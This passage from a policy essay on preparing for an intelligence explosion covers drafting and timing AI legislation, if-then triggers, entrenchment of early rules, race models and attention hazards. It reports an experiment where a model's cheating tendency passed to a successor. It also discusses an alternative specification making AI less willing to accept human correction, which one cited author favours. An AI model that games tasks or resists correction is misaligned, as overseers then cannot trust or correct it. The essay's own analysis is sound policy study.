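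Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Some of his suggestions had clear precedents. California already required large developers to publish their risk assessments, Illinois had legislated for outside audits, and in October Anthropic had given METR's evaluators access similar to its employees'. Other suggestions go well beyond California's disclosure rules, such as letting the government block risky training, or making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals need more scrutiny than the others but have received less. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has already dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

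On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office sets out aims that governments could endorse without agreeing on specific obligations. Britain plans to pursue the compact through its G20 presidency in 2027, so people who want to propose specific clauses know roughly when diplomats will need them.

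The US midterm elections were an even more predictable opening. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. New committee leaders will want bills soon, and the state laws are the obvious texts to adapt. A team that starts work on an original proposal now may be too late for the first bills but can prepare for later ones.

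### Turning an idea into a proposal

Suppose the two-person approval rule for changing a powerful model's instructions has done well in its pilot, and a team now wants AI companies in general to follow it. The rule is meant to stop one executive from secretly turning the model to personal use. The team can prepare it for adoption in five steps:

1. Name the event that would make people want it. Here it might be news that an executive had secretly changed a model's instructions. The team should also choose a scheduled opening, such as the start of a legislative session, in case no scandal occurs.
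2. Choose who would adopt it. A legislature could require the rule of every large developer, while a defence ministry could put it in its next contract for AI services. A contract covers fewer companies but needs far fewer votes. The team should find out which official would have to sign, and which staff member that official would ask for advice.
3. Write the legal text. It is quicker to amend an existing law than to write a new one, and SB 53 already defines a "large frontier developer" by computing power and revenue. The text also has to say what counts as a change, what happens in an emergency, who can inspect the records and what the penalty is.
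4. Prepare a short version and a long one. A minister may read a single page that gives the problem, the rule, its cost and the main objection. The minister's lawyers will want the full text, the results of the pilot and a list of weaker alternatives, with a note on which provisions the rule cannot work without.
5. Set a date for revising the draft, perhaps every six months, and include a review clause in the law itself. AI companies may soon stop giving models instructions in the form the text describes.

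The fourth step matters because opponents will ask for cuts when time is short. If the drafters have already decided that they can give up the fine but not the inspections, they are less likely to concede the inspections under pressure. The Treasury's experience suggests also preparing at least one serious alternative to the preferred option, with enough practical detail for somebody to carry it out.

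### If-then commitments

Some proposals are easier to pass as if-then commitments, which are promises to do something if a specified event occurs. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that AI will automate half of AI research this decade gives up little by accepting rules that apply only if it does. Someone who thinks this is likely gets the rules in place before the companies involved become more powerful.

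SB 53 includes a weak form of this. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the precautions they will take, and then comply with their own plan. They can change the plan as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public can see when a developer weakens its commitments, but the law doesn't prevent it from doing so.

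An agreed trigger point could also help because each advance in AI may seem too modest to treat as an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this problem to a frog in slowly heating water. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest setting the trigger at the point where AI does half of machine learning researchers' work. Governments could then debate whether AI has reached that point rather than whether to be alarmed.

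This trigger is hard to measure. Suppose researchers spent 60% of their time writing code in 2025, and AI now writes all of it. Compared with the 2025 workload, AI has automated 60% of the labour, which meets the trigger. But the researchers still work full days because they have moved on to tasks AI can't do, so an official who looked only at staff numbers would find no automation. If those remaining tasks go no faster than before, research has become at most two and a half times as productive (1 / 0.4).

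A usable trigger therefore has to name a baseline year and a list of tasks. It also has to name an outside body to do the measuring, because a company that faces new restrictions at 50% has a reason to report a lower figure. A trigger based on the speed of progress would be hard to measure too. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration would have met a trigger set at double speed, but the low end of its range would not have.

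Triggers also need to leave enough time to act. If a rule takes a year to put into practice and AI's share of the work rises from 25% to 50% in six months, a trigger at 50% comes too late. Two triggers would be safer. The first, perhaps at 20%, would oblige a government to appoint staff and consult the public, and the second would bring the rule into force. A false alarm at the first trigger would waste only some preparation.

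### Whether AI could write it all later

AI advisors will be able to draft a law in minutes, and current models can already produce a passable one. This is a good reason not to spend months polishing the wording of a proposal that may wait five years for its opening, but a much weaker reason to delay starting, because drafting was never the slow part. The Treasury's three pages were quick to write. California took a year to get from the veto to a law the governor would sign, and much of that time went on the experts' report and bargaining over the bill.

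AI can help with some of the slower work too. It could look for loopholes, compare a draft with every similar law, or predict each industry's objections. But a senator who sponsors a bill risks their reputation, and will usually want to hear from people whose judgement they already know. Officials also need time to get used to an unfamiliar idea. Once anybody can generate a plausible bill, officials will probably receive hundreds after every incident, and may rely even more on the few they have seen before.

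The objection is strongest in an extreme crisis. Cairney notes research on Britain suggesting that the usual need for softening can disappear when a crisis discredits the old ideas and their defenders. A government in that position might adopt an AI-written plan almost immediately. It would also be least able to notice a serious mistake in the plan, so it would benefit from being able to consult people who had already spent months arguing about the alternatives.

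A small team could reasonably spend a few weeks on a first draft and most of the following year showing it to the people who would vote for it, administer it or live under it. The team can ask the latest AI model to revise the draft whenever the law or technology changes, then have a lawyer check the result. If no official will discuss the idea even in private after a year, the team should find out why before writing another version.

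## Keeping early ideas from becoming fixed

A proposal that officials adopt in a hurry can stay in force for decades. People preparing for an intelligence explosion know little about the world their proposals will govern, so they risk premature entrenchment, in which an immature idea outlasts the reasons for it.

### How an idea becomes hard to remove

Laws get harder to change as courts and companies come to rely on them. In 1996 the US Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. A year later a federal appeals court read the protection very broadly in a case against America Online, and other courts followed. Companies then built businesses that depended on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list Section 230 among the early decisions that still shape the internet, and add that people have given very little thought to the equivalent rules for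 AI agents.

When an institution is built around an idea, its staff defend the idea because their jobs and budgets depend on it. The institution can also produce evidence that seems to confirm the idea. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes how the British scholar David Collingridge saw this happen in energy supply. Planners assumed that demand would grow and built extra supply in case it did. Consumers then used more energy, which seemed to prove the planners right. A future AI welfare office could make the same mistake if it funded only research that used its own definition of welfare.

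An idea can become fixed in a small field even if no law enforces it, because newcomers learn from the same few people. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Few scientists outside the lead industry's influence challenged him until the 1960s. If the few people who study post-explosion problems all start from MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten grand challenges, and that list divides the subject badly, most of the field will make the same mistake.

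### AI behaviour that passes from model to model

AI companies present their model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, as temporary. OpenAI writes its specification for at most three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to change its constitution for Claude in important ways. In Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), Tillman argues that the behaviour set out in these documents may still carry over to far more capable models, and describes four sources of inertia.

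Direct inertia can happen without any human decision, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, which can pass on the older models' tendencies. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on problems, discarded every attempt in which it cheated, and trained a second model on the rest without the instruction. The second model still tended to cheat, probably because it had learned from the first one's reasoning. Tillman thinks developers can correct specific, visible habits with new training data, but may find general attitudes much harder to change.

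Institutional inertia arises within the company because a specification reflects bargaining among engineers, lawyers, executives and customers that few people want to repeat. The company has also built its training methods around the document and learned where it fails from billions of conversations. Tillman worries most about a case in which a model's intelligence doubles every week for two or three months. Overworked supervisors would probably give each new model the previous one's specification because that seemed safest. After ten weeks, rules written for the first model would govern one that was, on this measure, about a thousand times as intelligent. AI might not help much with revising the rules, because it does better at tasks with clear measures of success. Supervisors who feared that a model was misaligned would also be reluctant to let it rewrite its own instructions.

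Inertia among users and developers comes from habit. Users objected when OpenAI tried to retire its GPT-4o model, and companies write software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. This inertia affects only existing uses of AI, and the most important uses may not exist yet.

Norm-setting inertia depends on public knowledge of how AI models behave. If everybody knows that the leading models are politically impartial, people will see that a president who demands a loyal one is breaking a norm. Tillman expects this kind of inertia to protect good behaviour more often than bad.

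The experiments show that particular tendencies can pass between models, but nobody has measured how much of a whole specification survives several generations. The institutional argument is probably the strongest of the four, because it relies on familiar facts about large companies.

Tillman advises developers to watch for "wet cement" moments, when models gain a new ability or role and nobody has settled how they should behave in it. One example is negotiating with people other than their users, which models rarely do and handle inconsistently. A Claude model running a vending machine might give a large discount to anyone who asks nicely, or drive a very hard bargain. The standards of honesty that developers choose for such deals now could spread to other companies' models.

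Developers could also choose behaviour that would be good at any level of intelligence, but Tillman finds few clear examples beyond honesty and impartiality. Tillman therefore recommends making later changes easier. A developer could write alternative specifications in advance, prepare training data and tests for them, and try them on internal models. One disputed alternative would make AI less willing to accept human correction, which Tillman thinks the best future may require. These preparations would also make bad changes easier. For example, a chief executive could use them to make a model personally loyal, so developers should require several people to approve their use.

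### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to tell which changes it needs. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

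*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma has proved less disabling than its strongest versions suggest. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators can predict much of the damage. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits known pollutants. Regulators have had more trouble when the cause of harm was new, when the harm depended on how people reacted, or when the technology was hard to define. The article places AI in the last group.

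Legislators can be more confident about a lasting safeguard against coups that use AI than about a lasting law on digital minds. People have centuries of experience in guarding against coups by dividing control over soldiers and money, and that experience still applies. There is no close precedent for what people owe to a mind that can copy itself.

The article's optimism also depends on having time to correct problems later. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before making manufacturers cut emissions, and this worked only because the environment didn't collapse first. Regulators would have far less time to catch up during an intelligence explosion.

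### Rules for mining the deep seabed

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea set detailed rules for deep-sea mining before the industry existed. Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. In the mid-1960s people predicted "untold wealth" from them, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Module 1 Lesson 1 Lecture Notes* (2022). In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the UN to treat the seabed as the common heritage of mankind, so that a few rich countries would not take it all. Formal negotiations on the convention lasted from 1973 to 1982.

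The convention created the International Seabed Authority to license mining in international waters and share the benefits. Its seabed rules, known as Part XI, relied on three assumptions:

- Mining would start soon, so the diplomats fixed detailed financial terms, including a fee of $1 million a year for each contractor.
- Mining would produce so much metal that it would hurt countries with mines on land, so the diplomats limited production.
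- Western companies would want access badly enough to share their technology with the Authority's own mining company and with poorer countries.

All three failed. Metal prices fell, and companies lost interest in mining several kilometres under water. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, largely because of Part XI, and several other industrial countries also stayed out. The convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect, and nearly all it received in its first decade came from developing countries.

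According to the United Nations' overview, the UN secretary-general opened informal talks in July 1990 to deal with the objections. The talks led to the *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which the General Assembly approved by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The agreement removed the production limits, the compulsory sharing of technology and the annual fee. Australia's delegate called it one of the rare moments when a generation can say its work is good and done, as reported in the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly Official Records* (1994).

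More than 30 years later, nobody has mined the international seabed commercially, and the Authority still has no rules for doing so. Its council delayed them again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that more than 40 governments want a moratorium, while 21 contractors hold 31 exploration contracts. Two contractors have taken the Authority to court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first contentious case before the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber.

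The United States never ratified the convention. It is now handling mining applications under a 1980 law that Congress meant to apply only until the country could join an acceptable treaty. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expects a US decision on its application by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued in September over an earlier step in the process.

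Diplomats could repair Part XI fairly easily because nobody had started mining, so no company stood to lose a working mine. Even so, the repair took 12 years, and it would be harder now that contractors have money at stake. Supporters of the convention can still count some of the early work as a success, since the Authority and the principle of common heritage survived and governments that oppose mining have somewhere to argue their case. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary law obliges even the United States to prevent pollution from seabed mining.

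### Whether durability is a reason to act

MacAskill and Moorhouse want to act early partly because precedents can last, but a bad precedent can last as long as a good one.

Suppose a rule has a chance *p* of lasting long enough to matter, and a chance *q* of being better than whatever people would otherwise have had. If a good rule helps as much as a bad one hurts, its expected value is proportional to:

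*p* × (2*q* − 1)

Only *q* determines whether the rule can be expected to help or harm, while a higher *p* makes the expected effect larger. So anyone who wants to act because precedents last must also show that the proposal is probably better than the alternative. A mediocre proposal may be an improvement if another country is about to set the rule anyway, but it may be worse than no rule if the question would otherwise stay open until AI advisors could help.

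The post *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* in effect sets *p* close to zero. It argues that there is no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to have any force after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that can do anything people can do, but better. It criticises animal advocates who expect AI to transform technology while today's bans on cultivated meat stay in place. It also argues that even if people solve alignment, nobody has explained how current law would still apply.

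An early rule would stop mattering only if its enforcers lost their power and whoever replaced them had no reason to keep it. That is plausible for a ban on selling cultivated meat, but less plausible for rules about who owns or controls things when the explosion begins, because the effects can outlast the rule. The tsars' laws are gone, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the modern Russian state still draws much of its power from land acquired between the mid-1500s and 1900, when Russia's territory grew about 50-fold. Similarly, a company that claims an asteroid under a law passed in 2027 might keep it after the law has lost its force.

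AI training could also keep present rules in force, since an AI system trained to obey today's law might go on enforcing it. The post itself recommends paying some attention to ways society might lock in its treatment of animals. Its argument is therefore stronger against rules for particular products than against decisions about property, power and the values of AI.

### Handing moral decisions to AI

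People could entrench today's moral beliefs by giving power to AI systems that hold them. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) favours eventually letting AI make most important decisions, but warns against AI that makes 21st-century morality permanent. It argues that nearly all past societies made terrible moral mistakes, so it would be suspicious if ours were an exception.

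Bentham's Bulldog would therefore hand over decisions only to AI systems that keep examining their values and are willing to change them. People would first need strong evidence that the systems were aligned, good at philosophy, consistent and reliable in less important decisions. An early handover should also be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that a handover to AI might be permanent by pointing out that humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But human rulers die and need other people's cooperation, while an AI system can copy itself unchanged and might control the courts that were supposed to remove it. A reversible handover would work only if humans could still enforce the reversal. Choosing the system is also difficult. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers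 whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, but the philosophers might prefer an AI that shared their assumptions.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a rule unless somebody votes to renew it. The evidence that this works is mixed and comes from individual cases, so we can't tell from it what would have happened without the date.

The USA PATRIOT Act set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two let the government collect business records. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect millions of Americans' phone records. Congress ended this bulk collection when the provision came up for renewal in 2015, and let it lapse in 2020. The government's power under the act to search a property and tell the owner later never had an expiry date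 and remains in force.

Other temporary measures have lasted. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, kept versions of it for more than 25 years, and then replaced it with a permanent law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

An expiry date seems to help most when opponents have learned something new by the time of the renewal vote. It can also end a popular rule. The US ban on many assault weapons expired in 2004 after Congress failed to renew it, although most Americans supported it in polls.

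Expiry dates suit new powers better than limits on power. A government that wants to keep a surveillance power with an expiry date has to persuade legislators to renew it. But if a limit on an AI company expires during an intelligence explosion, the company may by then be strong enough to block its renewal.

### Review clauses

A review clause keeps the rule in force but makes people reconsider it. The 1982 convention's clause required a conference 15 years after commercial seabed mining began. Mining never began, so the conference would never have met. The clause was meant to correct the diplomats' mistakes, but it depended on their mistaken forecast about mining. The 1994 agreement instead lets the Authority review the system at any time. A safer clause would require a review after a specified event or by a fixed date, whichever came first.

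Deadlines can't make people agree, though. Under the 1994 agreement, a country sponsoring a company that wants to mine can ask the Authority to complete its rules within two years. Nauru did so in 2021, but the Authority still hadn't completed them when the deadline passed in 2023.

The value of a review also depends on who controls it. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of being good, and a good rule helps as much as a bad one harms. If the rule stays in place, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A competent review that removes 70% of bad rules and 20% of good ones raises this to 0.36. If the companies that the rule restrains dominate the review, so that it removes 20% of bad rules and 50% of good ones, the expected value falls to −0.02.

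*Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends giving technical agencies more authority to tighten or loosen early controls as evidence arrives. That would be faster than passing new laws, but it would take decisions away from elected legislators, and the article acknowledges the resulting accountability problems.

### Temporary bans

A temporary ban can keep options open while people learn. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and research resumed. US authorities later relaxed the rules as the work proved safer than many had feared.

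Temporary bans may also last much longer than planned. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to pause commercial whaling and reconsider by 1990. The pause is still in force, partly because lifting it would take a three-quarters majority. Anyone proposing a temporary ban on space probes should decide beforehand how large a majority could end it.

A ban also delays benefits and restrains only those who accept it. The United States is preparing to license seabed mining while other countries are still arguing about a moratorium. A ban on sending probes to other stars would similarly fail unless every country able to launch them joined, and countries that obeyed it could fall behind one that didn't.

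### Rival proposals and stated assumptions

Researchers can reduce the chance that one framing dominates by publishing rival proposals together. For example, one draft law on digital minds might give rights to individual AI systems, while another regulates the companies that create them. Legislatures often copy existing texts, as Illinois did with the AI laws of California and New York, so the first complete draft has a large advantage. But writing a second draft takes people away from other work, and opponents can use disagreement among experts as an excuse to do nothing. If a vote is weeks away, one good draft is probably more useful than two.

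People who propose a plan can also state, for each provision, what would change their minds. In 1982 the diplomats could have written beside the production limits: "We assume that large-scale mining will begin by 1995. If it does not, remove these limits." Later officials would then have known which parts depended on the forecast. Opponents will quote such a statement as an admission of doubt. The proposers may also find excuses when the date comes, so it is best to let an outsider judge whether the condition has been met.

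## Raising attention without speeding a race

People who publish a proposal have to explain why it matters, but the explanation can speed up a race they want to prevent. Suppose a team argues for limits on mining in space because the first country to get there could permanently dominate the others. That argument may persuade a diplomat to negotiate, but it may also persuade a defence minister to try to get there first.

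Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called this danger an attention hazard. An adversary can't investigate every possible way to do harm, so anyone who points out the most powerful ones saves the adversary much of the search. Repeating a published idea can therefore be harmful. Bostrom listed ways that true information might cause harm, but did not estimate how often it does.

In an intelligence explosion, harm could come from ordinary competition as well as from malice. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to gain overwhelming power has a reason to start an AI programme, spend more on an existing one, or skip safety tests that slow it down.

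### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the decision to skip safety measures when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

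A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses the safety level that suits it best given what the others do, and they compare three levels of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

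| Enmity (*e*) | Highest possible capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners when they are weak, so a disaster requires a weak winner, which is possible only if every team is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind. As capability varies more (a higher *µ*), the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance of a close race, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case in the last row.

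The situation in the first column is hard to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 by pointing out that researchers then had little idea how hard AI was to build. Developers now know much more about what their money and chips can produce.

All three columns concern what teams know about capabilities, whereas a paper about the power of superintelligence changes what they think winning is worth. In the model, this changes the enmity. For any values of winning (*W*), a rival's success (*L*) and a disaster (*D*):

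*e* = (*W* − *L*) / (*W* − *D*)

Suppose two governments each value winning at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0. Enmity (*e*) is then 0.5, and if *µ* is 1 and capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 42%. If an essay convinced both governments that winning is worth 200, enmity would rise to 0.75 and the chance of disaster to 56%. If it instead convinced them to value a disaster at −100, enmity would fall to 0.25 and the chance of disaster to 23%.

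Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous too. When *e* and *µ* are both 1 and capabilities are public, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%.

### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete, and the chance that a state wins depends on its lead and on how decisive the race is (*m*):

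chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20. More decisive races, those with a higher *m*, are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting corners.

Public knowledge of capabilities can then reduce risk if states learn they are far apart and compete less, or increase it if they learn they are close and cut corners to win. In an example with high enmity (0.9) and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m*, the decisiveness of the race, reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive towards the end. If they are right, openness about progress reduces risk at first but increases it later.

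Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. But this one should worry any author tempted to exaggerate a rival's progress to get a government's attention.

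Both models also assume a fixed set of competitors, so neither covers a government that reads a report and decides to enter the race. That may be the most serious attention hazard, and the evidence on it comes from history.

### Three warnings and what followed

#### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. The letter warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one, and it urged the government to speed up American research. Roosevelt set up a committee that autumn, and the United States had a bomb six years later.

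The letter probably contributed less to this than the order of events suggests. The committee had little money at first, and a 1941 British report concluding that a bomb was feasible did more to persuade American leaders to fund a huge programme. The letter didn't prompt Germany's uranium research either, because that had begun earlier in 1939.

Fear of a German bomb drove the American programme, but Germany never came close to building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1947 issue of *Newsweek* in which Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's finding that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war, so a race can continue after the fear that started it has passed.

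#### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

The most direct evidence of an attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, sent to a colleague in April 1999. He wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about them. *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2010) concludes that overheated American warnings provoked al-Qaeda's efforts.

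People rarely name a warning as the reason for their interest, as Zawahiri did, but the dates are uncertain. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* says the programme began in May 1999, a month after the message, which fits Leitenberg's account. But Leitenberg dates the effort from 1997. Al-Qaeda's leaders had also wanted weapons of mass destruction for years, so the warnings may have directed an existing ambition towards one kind of weapon. Zawahiri was also recommending a book on the subject to his colleague, and may have simplified the story.

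The programme had a budget of a few thousand dollars and failed. The case shows that public warnings can attract a hostile group's interest, but the group still needs the skill to act on it. A large government that read about superintelligence would have far more money and talent.

#### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and expected the government to take over the effort. That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, as MeriTalk reported.

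Some readers concluded that the essays had probably influenced the commission. The similarity and the five-month gap make this plausible, but the commission's job is to study competition with China, and it could have reached the same idea on its own. Commissioner Jacob Helberg defended the proposal with the familiar argument that countries that are first to exploit a new technology often shift the balance of power. Establishing the cause would require early drafts of the report or testimony about what the commissioners and their staff had read.

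If the essays did have an influence, it was selective. Aschenbrenner wrote at length about the danger of losing control of superintelligence, but critics noted that the commission's recommendations didn't mention AI safety. Officials who accept an author's case for urgency may not accept the case for caution.

### Whether silence would be safer

Rivals can't agree to limit something they don't understand. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that leaders who knew how much wealth was coming might care more about managing the explosion well and less about getting a slightly larger share. Agreements to share power also have to come before anyone knows who will win, so leaders need to learn about the stakes early.

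Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about what makes a race dangerous. Sarah Kreps blames a long period of uncertainty, in which governments misjudge one another, and argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. The formal models support each view under some conditions, because public knowledge calms rivals who are far apart in the race and alarms those who are close. Both accounts allow authors to explain the risks to governments, but they differ more over whether authors should encourage haste.

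Another objection to silence is that, by late 2026, superintelligence is already a public topic. The heads of leading AI companies and the British prime minister discuss it openly, and several of them have called for slower development. One more general paper on its importance will hardly change how many people pursue it.

But leaders can talk about superintelligence without believing that the first to build it will win everything. Mazarr observed in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be acting on that belief. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr also thinks that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps, none of which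 would give a country complete dominance. Persuading either government that a lead of a few months would be decisive could therefore still do harm, especially if the claim were wrong.

### Topics that are still obscure

An attention hazard is most serious when a capable reader would learn something new, could act on it soon, and would gain at other people's expense.

First-mover advantage in space meets two of these conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on Earth. A country that claimed those resources first could dominate the others without fighting them. Many officials who follow AI have probably never considered this. They can't do much about it yet, though, because a serious attempt to claim the resources would need far more capable robots and cheaper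 launches.

Staying silent about space is also risky. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries would be more likely to stop a grab for resources, while they still could, if international law clearly prohibited it. Diplomats are unlikely to negotiate such a rule unless somebody explains why it matters, and major agreements on space may come soon. This is a strong reason to publish the general argument, but a ranking of sites to claim first would help a country that wanted to break the rule more than it would help the negotiators.

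Detailed work on how someone might use AI to seize a government is more dangerous. The general idea is already public, but a list of a particular country's weakest safeguards would be new to most plotters and immediately useful to them. Research on the welfare of digital minds is much less hazardous, because a country gains little by finding out first whether an AI system can suffer.

### Choices open to an author

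#### Audience

An author can write for the people who would negotiate or enforce a limit, such as treaty lawyers, legislators and safety regulators. This probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. Even a small audience can be risky. Einstein's letter went privately to a single reader, but he was one of the few people able to start a bomb programme. Authors should therefore consider what each reader could do with the information.

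#### Framing

The race model supports emphasising losses that everyone would share, since this lowers enmity. Emphasising shared benefits should help in the same way, because it makes a rival's success look less bad. But the history of the atomic bomb suggests that stressing a shared danger may achieve little when people fear their enemy more. The physicist Edward Teller feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to delay. The bomb project's calculations showed that ignition was improbable, but some of the scientists were still worried when they tested the bomb.

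The framing also has to be honest, because an author who hides how much the winner might gain will lose the reader's trust when somebody else points it out. It is better to state the possible gain once, with its uncertainty, and spend the rest of the paper on the danger and the remedy.

Researchers could test framing by randomly giving officials one of two accurate briefings, one mostly about what the winner gains and the other mostly about what everyone could lose. The officials would then divide an imaginary budget among faster AI development, safety research and negotiations. A large difference between the two groups would be a useful warning, although their answers would not show what they would do in a real crisis.

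#### Private or public release

Keeping work private limits who can misuse it, but Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires because people infer that a hidden idea must be valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He inferred from this that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. His letter was not Stalin's only warning, because Soviet spies were also reporting on the Allied work.

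Private work also gets less criticism, so its mistakes are more likely to survive. A reasonable compromise is to publish the problem, the general argument and the proposed rule, and to share details of specific weaknesses only with people who can fix them. Bostrom's reasoning supports this division, since a precise account of a country's greatest vulnerabilities would help an adversary most.

#### Offering a way to cooperate

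An author who tells governments that a technology is powerful can also offer them an alternative to racing. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each country keeps the agreement because it would be worse off breaking it. If winning the race would bring large gains, however, the deal works only when the gap between the two countries is moderate.

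The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some evidence for this approach. Most countries without nuclear weapons have accepted inspections and received help with civilian nuclear technology. These include Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build a bomb, but the treaty did not stop North Korea from building one.

AI will be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so checking a limit on AI itself would expose too many of a country's secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisably different, for example through distinct hardware. Mazarr proposes a more modest start. He suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and work together against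 terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. An author could put either proposal beside the warning on the first page, so that an official who reads no further still learns of an alternative to racing.

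## Building legitimacy, trust and relationships

Even if an AI advisor drafts an excellent treaty, the people it binds still have to consent to it, and the governments that sign it have to trust each other. A decision has legitimacy when those it affects accept the authority of the people who made it and the procedure they used. People also have to strike some bargains before anyone knows who will win.

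### A bargain made before anyone wins

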